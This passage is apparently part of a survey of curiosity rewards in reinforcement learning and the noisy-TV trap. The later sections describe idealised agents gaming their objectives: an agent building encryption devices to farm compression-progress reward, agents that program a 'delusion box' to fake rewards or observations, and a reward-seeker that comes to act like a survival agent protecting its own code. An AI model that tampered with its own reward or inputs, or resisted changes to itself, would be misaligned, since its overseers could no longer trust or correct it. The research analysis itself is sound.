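Later experiments contradict *URLB*'s description of disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy TV. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' MiniGrid test, ensembles of models explored as well with the noise as without it, but in the video games they failed when the agent could call up random photographs. They did even worse in Super Mario Bros. when the pictures were random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the estimate breaks down when a trap contains many new states. The argument about averages depends on the models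 meeting the same situation repeatedly. If they use the current picture to predict the next one, every new picture is a new situation, and their predictions may again differ.

Ensembles can also fail in the opposite way. Jarrett and colleagues note that the models in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too early, which removes the reward from places the agent has not yet learned. Ensembles also require more computing resources. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an ensemble with 26.47 million parameters to a single world model with 2.65 million.

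### Information gain and rewards that fade

Disagreement between models approximates expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. Suppose two models predict a coin toss. If both give even odds, each prediction has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and so does their average. The expected information gain is 0 bits, and another toss would teach the agent nothing. If one model predicts heads with certainty and the other predicts tails with certainty, each prediction has an uncertainty of 0 bits, but their average still gives even odds, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The expected information gain is then 1 bit, because a single toss would show which model is right.

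*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) rewards information gain with a single network. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a bell curve for every weight instead of a single number. After each step, the agent calculates how the new observation would change these curves, and the reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new curves and the old. Once the agent has seen plenty of static, another frame of it should hardly change the curves.

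VIME weakens this fading because it divides each gain by a typical recent gain, calculated from the medians of recent trajectories, so the reward depends on relative size. If most steps bring 0.001 bits and the television brings 0.003, the television gets three times the typical reward, although the agent is learning almost nothing anywhere. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division has no lasting effect, because the differences between gains disappear once the agent has fully learned the model, but until then the television can still get the larger reward.

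VIME made progress on control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, where agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's world model with one that represents uncertainty more accurately and kept the policy training the same. Exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested, which directly supports the view that better uncertainty estimates improve exploration. But none of the tasks contained a noisy TV, so the result is little evidence on whether better estimates would free an agent already stuck watching one.

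For years, the claim that information gain fades rested mainly on intuition. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves it for environments whose next state is a fixed function of state and action plus Gaussian noise. If the agent doesn't rule out the true dynamics at the start, and its beliefs converge on those dynamics as it collects data, the information gain from another observation goes to zero. The value of each state then converges to its value under the task reward alone, so curiosity no longer distorts what the agent does.

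The proof concerns the limit of unlimited data. Under further assumptions, Caron and colleagues also show how fast the reward falls. It shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the world model's input, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α at 2 and d at 2, halving the reward takes 8 times as much data. With d at 20, it takes 4,096 times as much. The rate applies to data that the agent gathers without choosing what to observe, and an agent that chooses well may do better. Even so, a guarantee that the reward will fade is of limited use if the time this takes exceeds the whole training run.

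Caron and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the car-in-a-valley task with noise that was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. They compared two rewards computed from an ensemble of world models. One was expected information gain, and the other was predictive entropy, the total uncertainty of the prediction, which mixes noise with ignorance. Both agents used their models to plan up to 100 steps ahead. The agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with information gain and in 8 of 20 with predictive entropy.

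When the noise was the same everywhere, the figures were 17 and 10. Uniform noise gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, so most of the advantage in this test cannot come from avoiding noisy places. Caron and colleagues suggest that approximation errors still distort predictive entropy when the noise is uniform. In the uniform version, agents that received the same two rewards but did not plan scored no better than a random policy, so a sound estimate of ignorance was not enough to solve the task within the budget.

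### Remembering instead of predicting

Rewards based on episodic memory don't require a forecast. During an episode, a single run through the environment, the agent stores the features of each observation. The reward for a new observation grows with the distance between its features and the nearest ones in memory. The agent clears the memory when the episode ends.

Clearing the episodic memory at the start of each episode keeps the reward from disappearing for good. In Jarrett and colleagues' noise-free maze, the agent with random network distillation reached all four parts, then abruptly stopped exploring because nothing was new any more. With an episodic memory, familiar rooms earn reward again in each episode, so the agent keeps crossing them and can reach what lies beyond. But an agent that knows the whole maze still earns the reward, so the reward doesn't measure ignorance.

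As with random network distillation, noise that repeats is harmless once the agent has seen every picture, but static rarely repeats. On a screen of 100 pixels, each black or white at random, two frames differ in about 50 pixels on average. Even with 1,000 frames in memory, the nearest one will typically differ from the next frame in about 34 pixels. A small turn of the head in a familiar room might change only a few pixels, so if the agent compares raw images, the television still gets the highest novelty score.

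The closest experimental evidence comes from related methods. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting visits to each state reliably avoided noise in MiniGrid, but they note that counting is impractical when there are very many states. In their own tests, random network distillation, which also rewards unfamiliar observations and makes no forecast, failed when the television could show many different pictures. An episodic memory that compares pictures directly should have the same weakness.

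The designer can reduce the problem by choosing features that leave out the noise, though inverse-dynamics features will still encode the picture if the agent has a remote control. The designer can also measure the distance between two observations by the number of actions it takes to get from one to the other. Any two frames of static are then one action apart, because a single press of the remote control can turn one into the other. But the agent has to learn this distance from experience, and a network that has never seen either frame may not predict that they are so close.

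## The view that learning should be rewarded, not surprise

An agent cannot easily measure what it doesn't know, but it can measure what it has just learned, by testing its world model before and after an update. Schmidhuber took this route in his second paper of 1991. In the simplest version, the reward is the drop in prediction error on a single step:

r = e(s, a; θ_old) − e(s, a; θ_new)

Here θ_old and θ_new are the world model before and after it trains on the step, and e is the prediction error. The agent gets no reward for an error that training does not reduce, however large the error is.

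### Testing both models on the same data

In the two-room example, the error in the room of unfamiliar objects halves on each visit, while the error at the television stays at 0.3.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, error before the update | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Room, error after the update | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Room, reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Television, average reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

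The rewards in the room add up to at most 1, the agent's initial error. The television's average reward is zero, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does better by walking to a new room, however far away it is.

Both errors have to be measured on the same data. If the agent compared its error on this step with its error on the last one, it could walk from the television to a blank wall, see its error drop from 0.3 to 0 and collect 0.3 points without learning anything. It would lose 0.3 points when it walked back, unless the designer had set negative rewards to zero, as Bhaskara and Wang do in their experiments. The agent could then earn 0.3 points on every round trip.

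An agent rewarded for drops in prediction error could also earn reward without moving, because frames of static that lie farther from the average frame give larger errors. If half the frames give an error of 0.1 and the other half an error of 0.5, the error drops by 0.4 on a quarter of all steps. If the agent is not penalized when the error rises, it earns an average of 0.1 points per step forever. Comparing the old and new models on the same frame avoids this problem, because any difference between their errors then comes from the update.

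### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that gives an outcome the probability p lets the agent store that outcome in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions shorten the records. The agent in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) keeps all its observations and looks for ever shorter descriptions of them. It finds data with a short description beautiful, but is bored by them once it knows them. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) therefore defines interestingness as the first derivative of beauty, the rate at which the data are becoming simpler to the observer.

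Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, writes the reward as

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the agent's whole history up to the latest observation, and C(p, h) is the cost of encoding that history with the compression program p.

Suppose the agent has recorded a thousand binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. At first it stores them one by one, which takes 1,000 bits. When it notices the pattern, it can store them in 50 bits, and its reward is the 950 bits saved. The next day, storing the same digits takes 50 bits with both the old program and the new one, so the agent gets no reward. It also gets no reward for a thousand coin tosses, because storing them takes about 1,000 bits with any program.

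The old and new programs must again encode the same history. If the agent instead compared the old program's encoding length for the earlier history with the new program's for the extended one, every new observation would add to the second length and reduce the reward, so the agent would do best to look at a blank wall.

Using the whole history also accounts for forgetting. A network that learns a new room may lose part of what it knew about an old one, and the whole-history reward subtracts that loss from the gain. The one-step reward counts only the gain, so an agent might be able to earn extra reward by forgetting and relearning.

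An agent receives this reward only after it has learned something, so it has to guess where its next progress will come from. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats this guess as the real problem and redefines interestingness as a forecast of that progress. *Position*, a set of slides by Schmidhuber and Herrmann on the same work, plots the length of an object's shortest known description against the effort spent on it. The curve falls in sudden steps separated by flat stretches. The agent knows the curve only up to the present, and it can't tell from a flat stretch alone whether another drop lies ahead.

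### Why one frame is not enough

The television's zero in the table is correct only if an update leaves the error at 0.3, but the error usually falls on the frame that the model has just trained on.

Suppose the world model is a table, and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. The prediction error then shrinks by a tenth, whether the observation is a frame of static or a chair. The one-step reward is therefore a tenth of the prediction error, so the agent is as strongly attracted to the television as it would be under prediction-error curiosity. The next frame pulls the prediction somewhere else, but the agent never retests the model on the old frame, so it never records the loss of accuracy.

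The reward at the television would fade if the updates became smaller as the agent saw more frames. But networks in reinforcement learning usually have to keep adapting, because the policy keeps bringing in new data. They behave less regularly than the table, but Bhaskara and Wang found the same weakness in them. A single update can greatly reduce the error on any step, learnable or not, and the error right after the update is a noisy estimate of the long-run error.

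Two recent methods deal with this by replacing one of the two errors with the output of a second network, which averages over many steps. Learning Progress Monitoring replaces the old model's error, and Curiosity-Critic replaces the new model's.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues train the world model in cycles. Within each cycle the model stays fixed while the agent gathers experience.

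1. After each step, the agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error of its prediction, ε = log MSE.
2. It stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue of recent steps.
3. At the end of the cycle, the world model trains on the stored transitions. The second network, g, trains on the queue, whose errors all come from the model as it was before this update. So g learns how large the old model's error would have been for a given observation and action.
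4. In the next cycle, the reward for each step is the predicted old error minus the actual new one:

r = g(o, a) − ε

The agent computes this reward before the world model has trained on the new observation, so memorising the last frame doesn't directly increase the reward. At the television, g settles at the average log error. Each frame's log error is a little above or below that average, and the rewards average zero. The two errors no longer come from the same frame, so a single reward still depends partly on luck.

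The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. In the room, the error halves on every visit, so each visit earns log 2, or about 0.69. Reducing the error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.5. This keeps the incentive from fading while the model still has something to learn, but it can also hold an agent in a place where the remaining improvements are too small to be useful.

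Hou and colleagues connect the reward to information gain. They assume that the log-likelihood of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error, in the form −c log MSE plus a constant. They motivate this by supposing that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. For an idealised version of the reward, they then prove that

r ≥ information gain / c

and that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero. The converse holds too, under a further condition on the likelihood. A companion result explains the second network. If the agent used the error of one particular old model instead of an expected error, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information.

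Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which is more than the inequality shows. With c at 1, a reward of 5 is compatible with an information gain of 5 or of 0.1, so the agent could get a larger reward in one place than in another while learning less there. The result for zero information gain is more useful against a noisy TV, but it also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which random photographs on a screen do not. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily say what happens to the theorems without this assumption, and they rely on experiments instead.

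One experiment used images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. With variance subtraction, the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, they took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two transitions until then.

A larger test used MiniWorld, a simulator of three-dimensional rooms. Agents explored a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states on intrinsic reward alone. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. A third version had no noise. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,347.6 states across the three versions, about 62% of the total and 95.3 more than the next best method. They visited the most states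 in both noisy mazes, with 1,434.0 and 1,340.0. In the noise-free maze, a method based on episodic memory and temporal distance came first with 1,276.1, although Hou and colleagues write that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, had the highest coverage in all three. The averages imply that their agents visited about 1,269 states there, so the two methods were nearly equal.

The method sacrificed more exploration in the noise-free version of the car-in-a-valley task. Hou and colleagues measured exploration by dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations.

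| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth of the seven methods tested. With noise it came first, but it led disagreement by only 6 percentage points, and its five runs had a standard deviation of almost 15. The order of the top two is therefore less certain than the contrast with inverse-dynamics features, which is far too large for chance to explain.

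Hou and colleagues also tested their method on two versions of Atari games, the original and one in which an idle action displayed random photographs. They report that their method did best in four of the six tests. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward. After each update, the agent would receive the total drop in error over all the steps it has taken, so learning one room by forgetting another would bring little reward. Computing this directly is impractical because the agent would have to test its world model on its whole history after each update, so the total work would grow with the square of the number of steps.

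The sum becomes much simpler if the agent adds up its rewards over the whole of training without discounting. A step taken at time t contributes a drop in error at every later update, until the last one at time T:

[e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)] + [e(θₜ₊₁) − e(θₜ₊₂)] + … + [e(θ_T) − e(θ_T₊₁)]

Each intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave e(θₜ) − e(θ_T₊₁). This is the error on a step when the agent took it minus the error on the same step at the end of training. In the two-room example, the first visit to the room contributes 1 − 0 = 1 and the second contributes 0.5. Each visit to the television contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

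During training, nobody knows what the error will be at the end. Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the expected error of a fully trained model, the noise floor, and train a small network called the critic to estimate it. After each step the agent measures its error, trains the world model on the step and measures the error again. The second measurement becomes a training example for the critic, and the reward is

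r = e(s, a; θₜ) − φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is the critic's estimate. The critic only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict, which is usually easier than predicting it.

Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards follow from the same formula, with cruder estimates in place of φ.

- If the designer assumes that everything is learnable, the remaining error is 0 and the reward is e(s, a; θₜ), the prediction error. This also covers inverse-dynamics features, which only change how the agent measures the error.
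- If the designer takes the error just after the update as the remaining error, the reward is e(s, a; θₜ) − e(s, a; θₜ₊₁), the one-step progress.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that the method corrects some of its own mistakes. If the critic underestimates the noise at the television, the reward there stays too high, so the agent keeps returning and each visit gives the critic another example. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If the critic overestimates the error that will remain in a learnable room, the reward there is too low, and the agent has less reason to return and collect the examples that would correct the estimate.

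Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started just inside the noisy right half. The world model had to predict the pattern from the cell's position, and they measured its average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps. They ran each method five times.

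| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Time in the learnable half late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
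| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

One-step progress partly avoided the trap but did worse than moving at random, as expected from a method that rewards the latest noisy frame. Random network distillation was trapped only when it received the pixels, because each pattern of 200 random pixels is always new. When it received the position instead, each cell became familiar after a few visits.

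Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that a random walk does unusually well in an open grid, where it soon drifts into the learnable half, and would do much worse in a maze. The layout also helped the critic, whose input was the row and column of each cell. Because the noise depended only on the column, the critic could learn about thirty cells at once from a few visits to a noisy column. A version of the critic that kept a separate estimate for each cell ended with almost as low an error, 1.91, but took 25,300 steps to bring the error below 3, against 13,400 for the network.

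The visit-count agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent on noisy cells, but the random agent spent more time on them. The final error must therefore depend on something besides the share of useful visits, perhaps the order of the visits. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method with images or in larger environments.

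### Progress in the parameters

All these methods infer learning from a falling error. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object that a network's error does not always fall while the network learns. It sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops abruptly, and it sometimes rises before a lasting improvement. An agent rewarded for reducing the error would earn nothing during the level stretch and lose reward during the rise, although the network may be learning in both.

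They look for progress in the network's parameters. When a network trains on an example, the gradient shows in which direction and how strongly the example pulls each parameter. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients, which many training algorithms compute anyway. Pulls that persist from one example to the next build up in the average, while random ones cancel. The score of an example is

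(1/√d) × sum over all parameters of |gᵢ × mᵢ / sᵢ|

where d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the example's gradient for parameter i, mᵢ is the momentum, and sᵢ is a scale that normally equals the recent average of the squared gradient.

Suppose static pulls one parameter by +1 and −1 in turn, while a learnable room pulls another by 0.2 every time. The first parameter's momentum is close to 0, so another frame of static scores close to 0 despite its strong pull. The second has a momentum of 0.2 and a scale of 0.04, so the room scores 0.2 × 0.2/0.04 = 1. Because the score uses an absolute value, an example that pulls against the current direction of learning also scores. Otherwise, the agent would prefer examples that push the network further in that direction.

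In a test without movement, an agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier would train on. The groups had 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% random labels. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often, and the area under its loss curve was 23% larger than with uniform choice. With Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the agent chose all four groups about equally often and learned about as fast as with uniform choice. Once the classifier had learned what it could, the agent chose the noise-free group slightly less often than the others, because the gradients there had shrunk to almost nothing.

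The advantage was clearer in MultiRoom, a set of grid worlds in which an agent has to pass through a chain of closed doors to reach a goal. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so when it turns, it sees things it could not have predicted from its previous observation. Turning on the spot therefore works like a weak noisy TV. Blad and colleagues took the curiosity agent of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues and replaced only the prediction error in its reward, keeping its inverse-dynamics features and its training. They ran each version 50 times per environment. With six rooms, the prediction-error agent did hardly better than an agent with no curiosity, while the agent with the new reward still solved the task. The prediction-error agent also turned more and moved forward less.

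Blad and colleagues expect that Learning Progress Monitoring might also help in MultiRoom, but they did not test it there. Their experiments also do not settle their main objection, because in the tests with images their score ranked the groups in the same order as a reward based on falling loss. Those tests therefore included no case in which the loss misled the agent but the parameters did not. They accept that the score cannot distinguish useful learning from memorisation.

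### Secrets made to be revealed

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, according to the live report by The New Atlantis (2009). In the discussion afterwards, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection, recorded in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*. He suggested that an agent that maximised compression progress would build devices that encrypt a very regular stream of digits with a random secret key and later reveal the key to the agent.

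Suppose the stream is an encrypted gigabyte of zeros. It looks like 8 billion random bits, and an agent that can't break the cipher has to store all of them. When the device reveals the 256-bit key, the agent can replace the stream with the key and a short decryption program, and it earns almost 8 billion bits of compression progress. The device then picks a new key. A scientific discovery that shortened the agent's records by a million bits would earn about one eight-thousandth as much.

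Comparing both programs on the same history does not help here, because the drop in description length is real. Limiting how much reward the agent can get from one body of data does not help either, since each new stream offers more. The agent does learn something each time, but only a key that was made to be learned. Arbital treats this as an example of a general mistake, in which the designer considers a few ways to satisfy an objective, finds that science and art score highest among them, and overlooks a higher-scoring option that a more thorough search would find.

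Looks examines a similar thought experiment that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a random n-bit seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, which the agent stores in full. The agent then looks up the seed and compresses the sequence to roughly n bits. With a 40-bit seed, the agent saves about a trillion bits.

Whether this works depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description. If only the length of the program counts, the agent gains nothing from learning the seed, because it could already describe the sequence with a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the first few digits. That program would run for a very long time, but this measure ignores running time. If the measure also adds the logarithm of the running time, as one that Schmidhuber had proposed earlier does, the search makes the description slightly more complex.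 For a seed of n bits, Looks puts the complexity at about n + log n before the agent learns the seed and about n afterwards. For a 40-bit seed, the gain is about 5 bits instead of a trillion. The same argument would also shrink the gain from Yudkowsky's device.

Looks doesn't think this rescues the principle. Both replies assume an agent that has the search program before it sees the seed. But Schmidhuber intends compression progress for agents with limited computing power, which could not run that search, so the trick still works on them. Tests of Learning Progress Monitoring, Curiosity-Critic and Gradient-Momentum Coupling in noisy environments provide no evidence either way, because the noise has no key for the agent to find.

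As a repair, Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, giving zero weight to pseudorandom sequences and more to books or human faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer would have to decide in advance which kinds of knowledge matter. An agent that gives faces a high weight might also still build a machine that encrypts pictures of faces.

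## The view that self-deception depends on what is maximised

An agent with Yudkowsky's encryption device gets reward by arranging what it will later observe. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider a more extreme case, in which four idealised agents can write their own observations. They argue that three of the four would deceive themselves, but that the fourth, which aims only to learn about its environment, would not. On this view, whether an agent deceives itself depends on what it maximises, even if its reasoning is flawless.

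### Four agents and a box

The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every program that could generate its observations as a possible environment, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation, the agent discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the remaining programs. No real computer can do this, but Ring and Orseau use such an agent because they want to study the limits, and no computable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

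The four agents differ only in their utility and in how they weigh the future.

- The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps ahead.
- The goal-seeker gets 1 point, once, when its observations satisfy a goal. Each step of delay halves the value of that point.
- The prediction-seeker gets 1 point for every observation it predicts correctly, over the same number of steps as the reward-seeker.
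- The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many environments as possible by some distant date. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its history h.

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

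o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as each argument requires. They call their results statements and arguments because most fall short of theorems and proofs.

### Three agents that use the box

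The reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If the agent uses the box, its average reward is at least P. If it doesn't, its average reward is at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The second term assumes that a world without a box would give an honest agent the maximum reward. The agent does better with the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

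P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest behaviour earns 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure.

The real threshold could be much lower, because the derivation assumes the best case for honesty and the worst case for the box. If an honest agent also got 0.5 in a world without a box, any probability above one half that the box exists would be enough. If programming a box that isn't there did no harm, any probability above zero would be enough. This is the most secure of the four arguments, since what the box rewrites includes the reward. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, would offer no protection.

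The goal-seeker can make the box display the observations that count as success. If this takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 10, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and working without it is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

Ring and Orseau consider this condition easy to meet, but it depends on their steep discounting. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold for using the box to finish seven steps sooner would rise to 93%. If the faked success took as long as the real one, the agent would have no reason to cheat under this argument. The argument also assumes that the goal refers only to observations. Hibbard's proposal in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* avoids this assumption by defining utility over the agent's model of the environment.

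The argument about the prediction-seeker depends on the result that an ideal predictor makes about −log₂ p errors in an environment with prior probability p. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all environments with a delusion box together have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰. The agent would make about 10 errors before it was convinced that it had a box, and about 90 more while learning everything else. After the first 10, it can program the box to show a blank screen and avoid the other 90.

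But it can never avoid more than those 90 errors, because the environments in this theory are deterministic and an honest predictor would eventually stop making errors too. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that still has most of its world to learn. In a world with real noise, an honest predictor would never stop making errors, so the blank screen would remain attractive.

The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still observe the world. The prediction-seeker and the goal-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe what is happening outside.

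### Why the knowledge-seeker declines

The knowledge-seeker already knows what its own program will display. Suppose there are 32 possible environments, each with prior probability 1/32, and 16 contain a delusion box. The agent programs the box to show a blank screen, and the screen goes blank. This rules out the 16 environments without a box, so ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. A second blank screen rules out nothing, because all 16 remaining environments would produce it.

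If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, and each look rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ρ(h) falls to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and finally 1/32. The agent's utility rises from −1/2 to −1/32. A cleverer program would not help either. A deterministic program can't output more information than it takes in, so the agent learns at least as much from the unaltered view.

The example also shows that trying the box once can be informative, which is why Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not *consistently* use it. Their argument applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment and plans accordingly. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

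Orseau gave the same reason more informally in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent can fake a reward, but it can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows whatever it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility with this property.

### When the agent's own code can change

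In the first half of the paper, the agent can alter what it observes but not how it reasons. In the second half, the agent's code is in the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. Ring and Orseau compare the four agents with a survival agent, which gets 1 point for every step on which its code is unchanged.

In a special case, the only possible change to the reward-seeker turns it into a simpleton that makes the delusion box show a reward of 0 forever. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while it is intact and 0 once it is altered, so it earns reward exactly when it survives. The optimal reward-seeker therefore behaves just like the optimal survival agent. The proof covers only this case, but Ring and Orseau take the result to suggest that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could become survival agents under reasonable circumstances.

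The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, but watching for threats exposes it to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker has to protect its code as well, which makes it more cautious, but it gains nothing from staying intact unless it learns something new. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that the knowledge-seeker doesn't reduce to a survival agent. They also suggest that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments support the narrower claim that such an agent would keep doing what its own utility specifies.

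Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to define the failures that critics commonly attribute to AIXI as an agent embedded in its environment, and to prove that they occur.

### The opposite temptation

The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker have opposite weaknesses. The prediction-seeker chooses a blank screen because it can predict everything there. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeker as looking for observations it does not predict, which a noisy TV supplies endlessly.

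They also briefly consider a surprise-seeking agent, which gets 1 point for every wrong prediction. They conclude that it cannot use the delusion box to maximise its utility. This agent closely resembles the prediction-error agents that Burda and colleagues found stuck in front of a television, so an agent that has no use for a delusion box can still fall into a curiosity trap.

The knowledge-seeker's refusal also depends on the box running a deterministic program. If the box contained a Geiger counter and could display truly random digits, the agent would choose to show them without knowing what they would be.

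All of this agent's hypotheses are deterministic programs, so it cannot represent a fair coin as random. It can only suppose that some program contains the whole sequence of tosses. Each toss rules out roughly half of the remaining weight, and after 20 tosses ρ(h) has fallen to about a millionth. By the agent's own measure it is learning quickly, and the tosses never run out. In the earlier example, by contrast, the agent could learn nothing more from the inner environment once ρ(h) reached 1/32.

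A random source in the inner environment would have the same effect even without the box. Orseau acknowledged the problem to Muehlhauser, saying that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever, which one could reasonably call self-delusion. His argument that an agent can't introduce new knowledge assumes that the agent knows what it is introducing, but it can't know what a random source will produce.

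### From entropy to information

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, developed the agent further and proved that it explores optimally in the long run, but only in deterministic environments. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced a version that maximises expected information gain and includes random environments among its hypotheses. They showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

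Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call the older agents entropy-seeking and the newer one information-seeking. The difference lies in what each does with the agent's prediction. The probability that the agent gives to an observation e is

ξ(e) = sum over all hypotheses ν of w(ν) × ν(e)

where w(ν) is the agent's confidence in hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e if that hypothesis is true. An observation can be hard to predict because the agent spreads its confidence over several hypotheses, which is ignorance, or because the true hypothesis itself leaves the outcome open, which is noise. An entropy-seeking agent receives −log₂ ξ(e), the surprise, or in another version −ξ(e). Neither separates the two. An information-seeking agent receives

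uncertainty in w before the observation − uncertainty in w after it

so an observation that leaves its beliefs unchanged earns nothing.

Suppose a tile shows one of 16 symbols each time the agent looks at it, and the agent knows that all 16 are equally likely on every look. Each look then brings log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise and no information gain. After a hundred looks, an entropy-seeker has earned 400 bits and an information-seeker has earned none.

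| What the agent knows about the tile | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a new random symbol every time | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| It shows one fixed symbol, and the agent hasn't looked yet | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| It shows one fixed symbol, and the agent has seen it | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| It is either random or stuck on a star, with even odds | 2.83 bits | 0.83 bits |

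In the last row, 2 of the 2.83 bits are noise, because there is an even chance that the tile is random and a random tile has 4 bits of noise. If the agent looks and sees a circle, it knows that the tile is random. The next look is then worth 4 bits to an entropy-seeker, up from 2.83, and nothing to an information-seeker.

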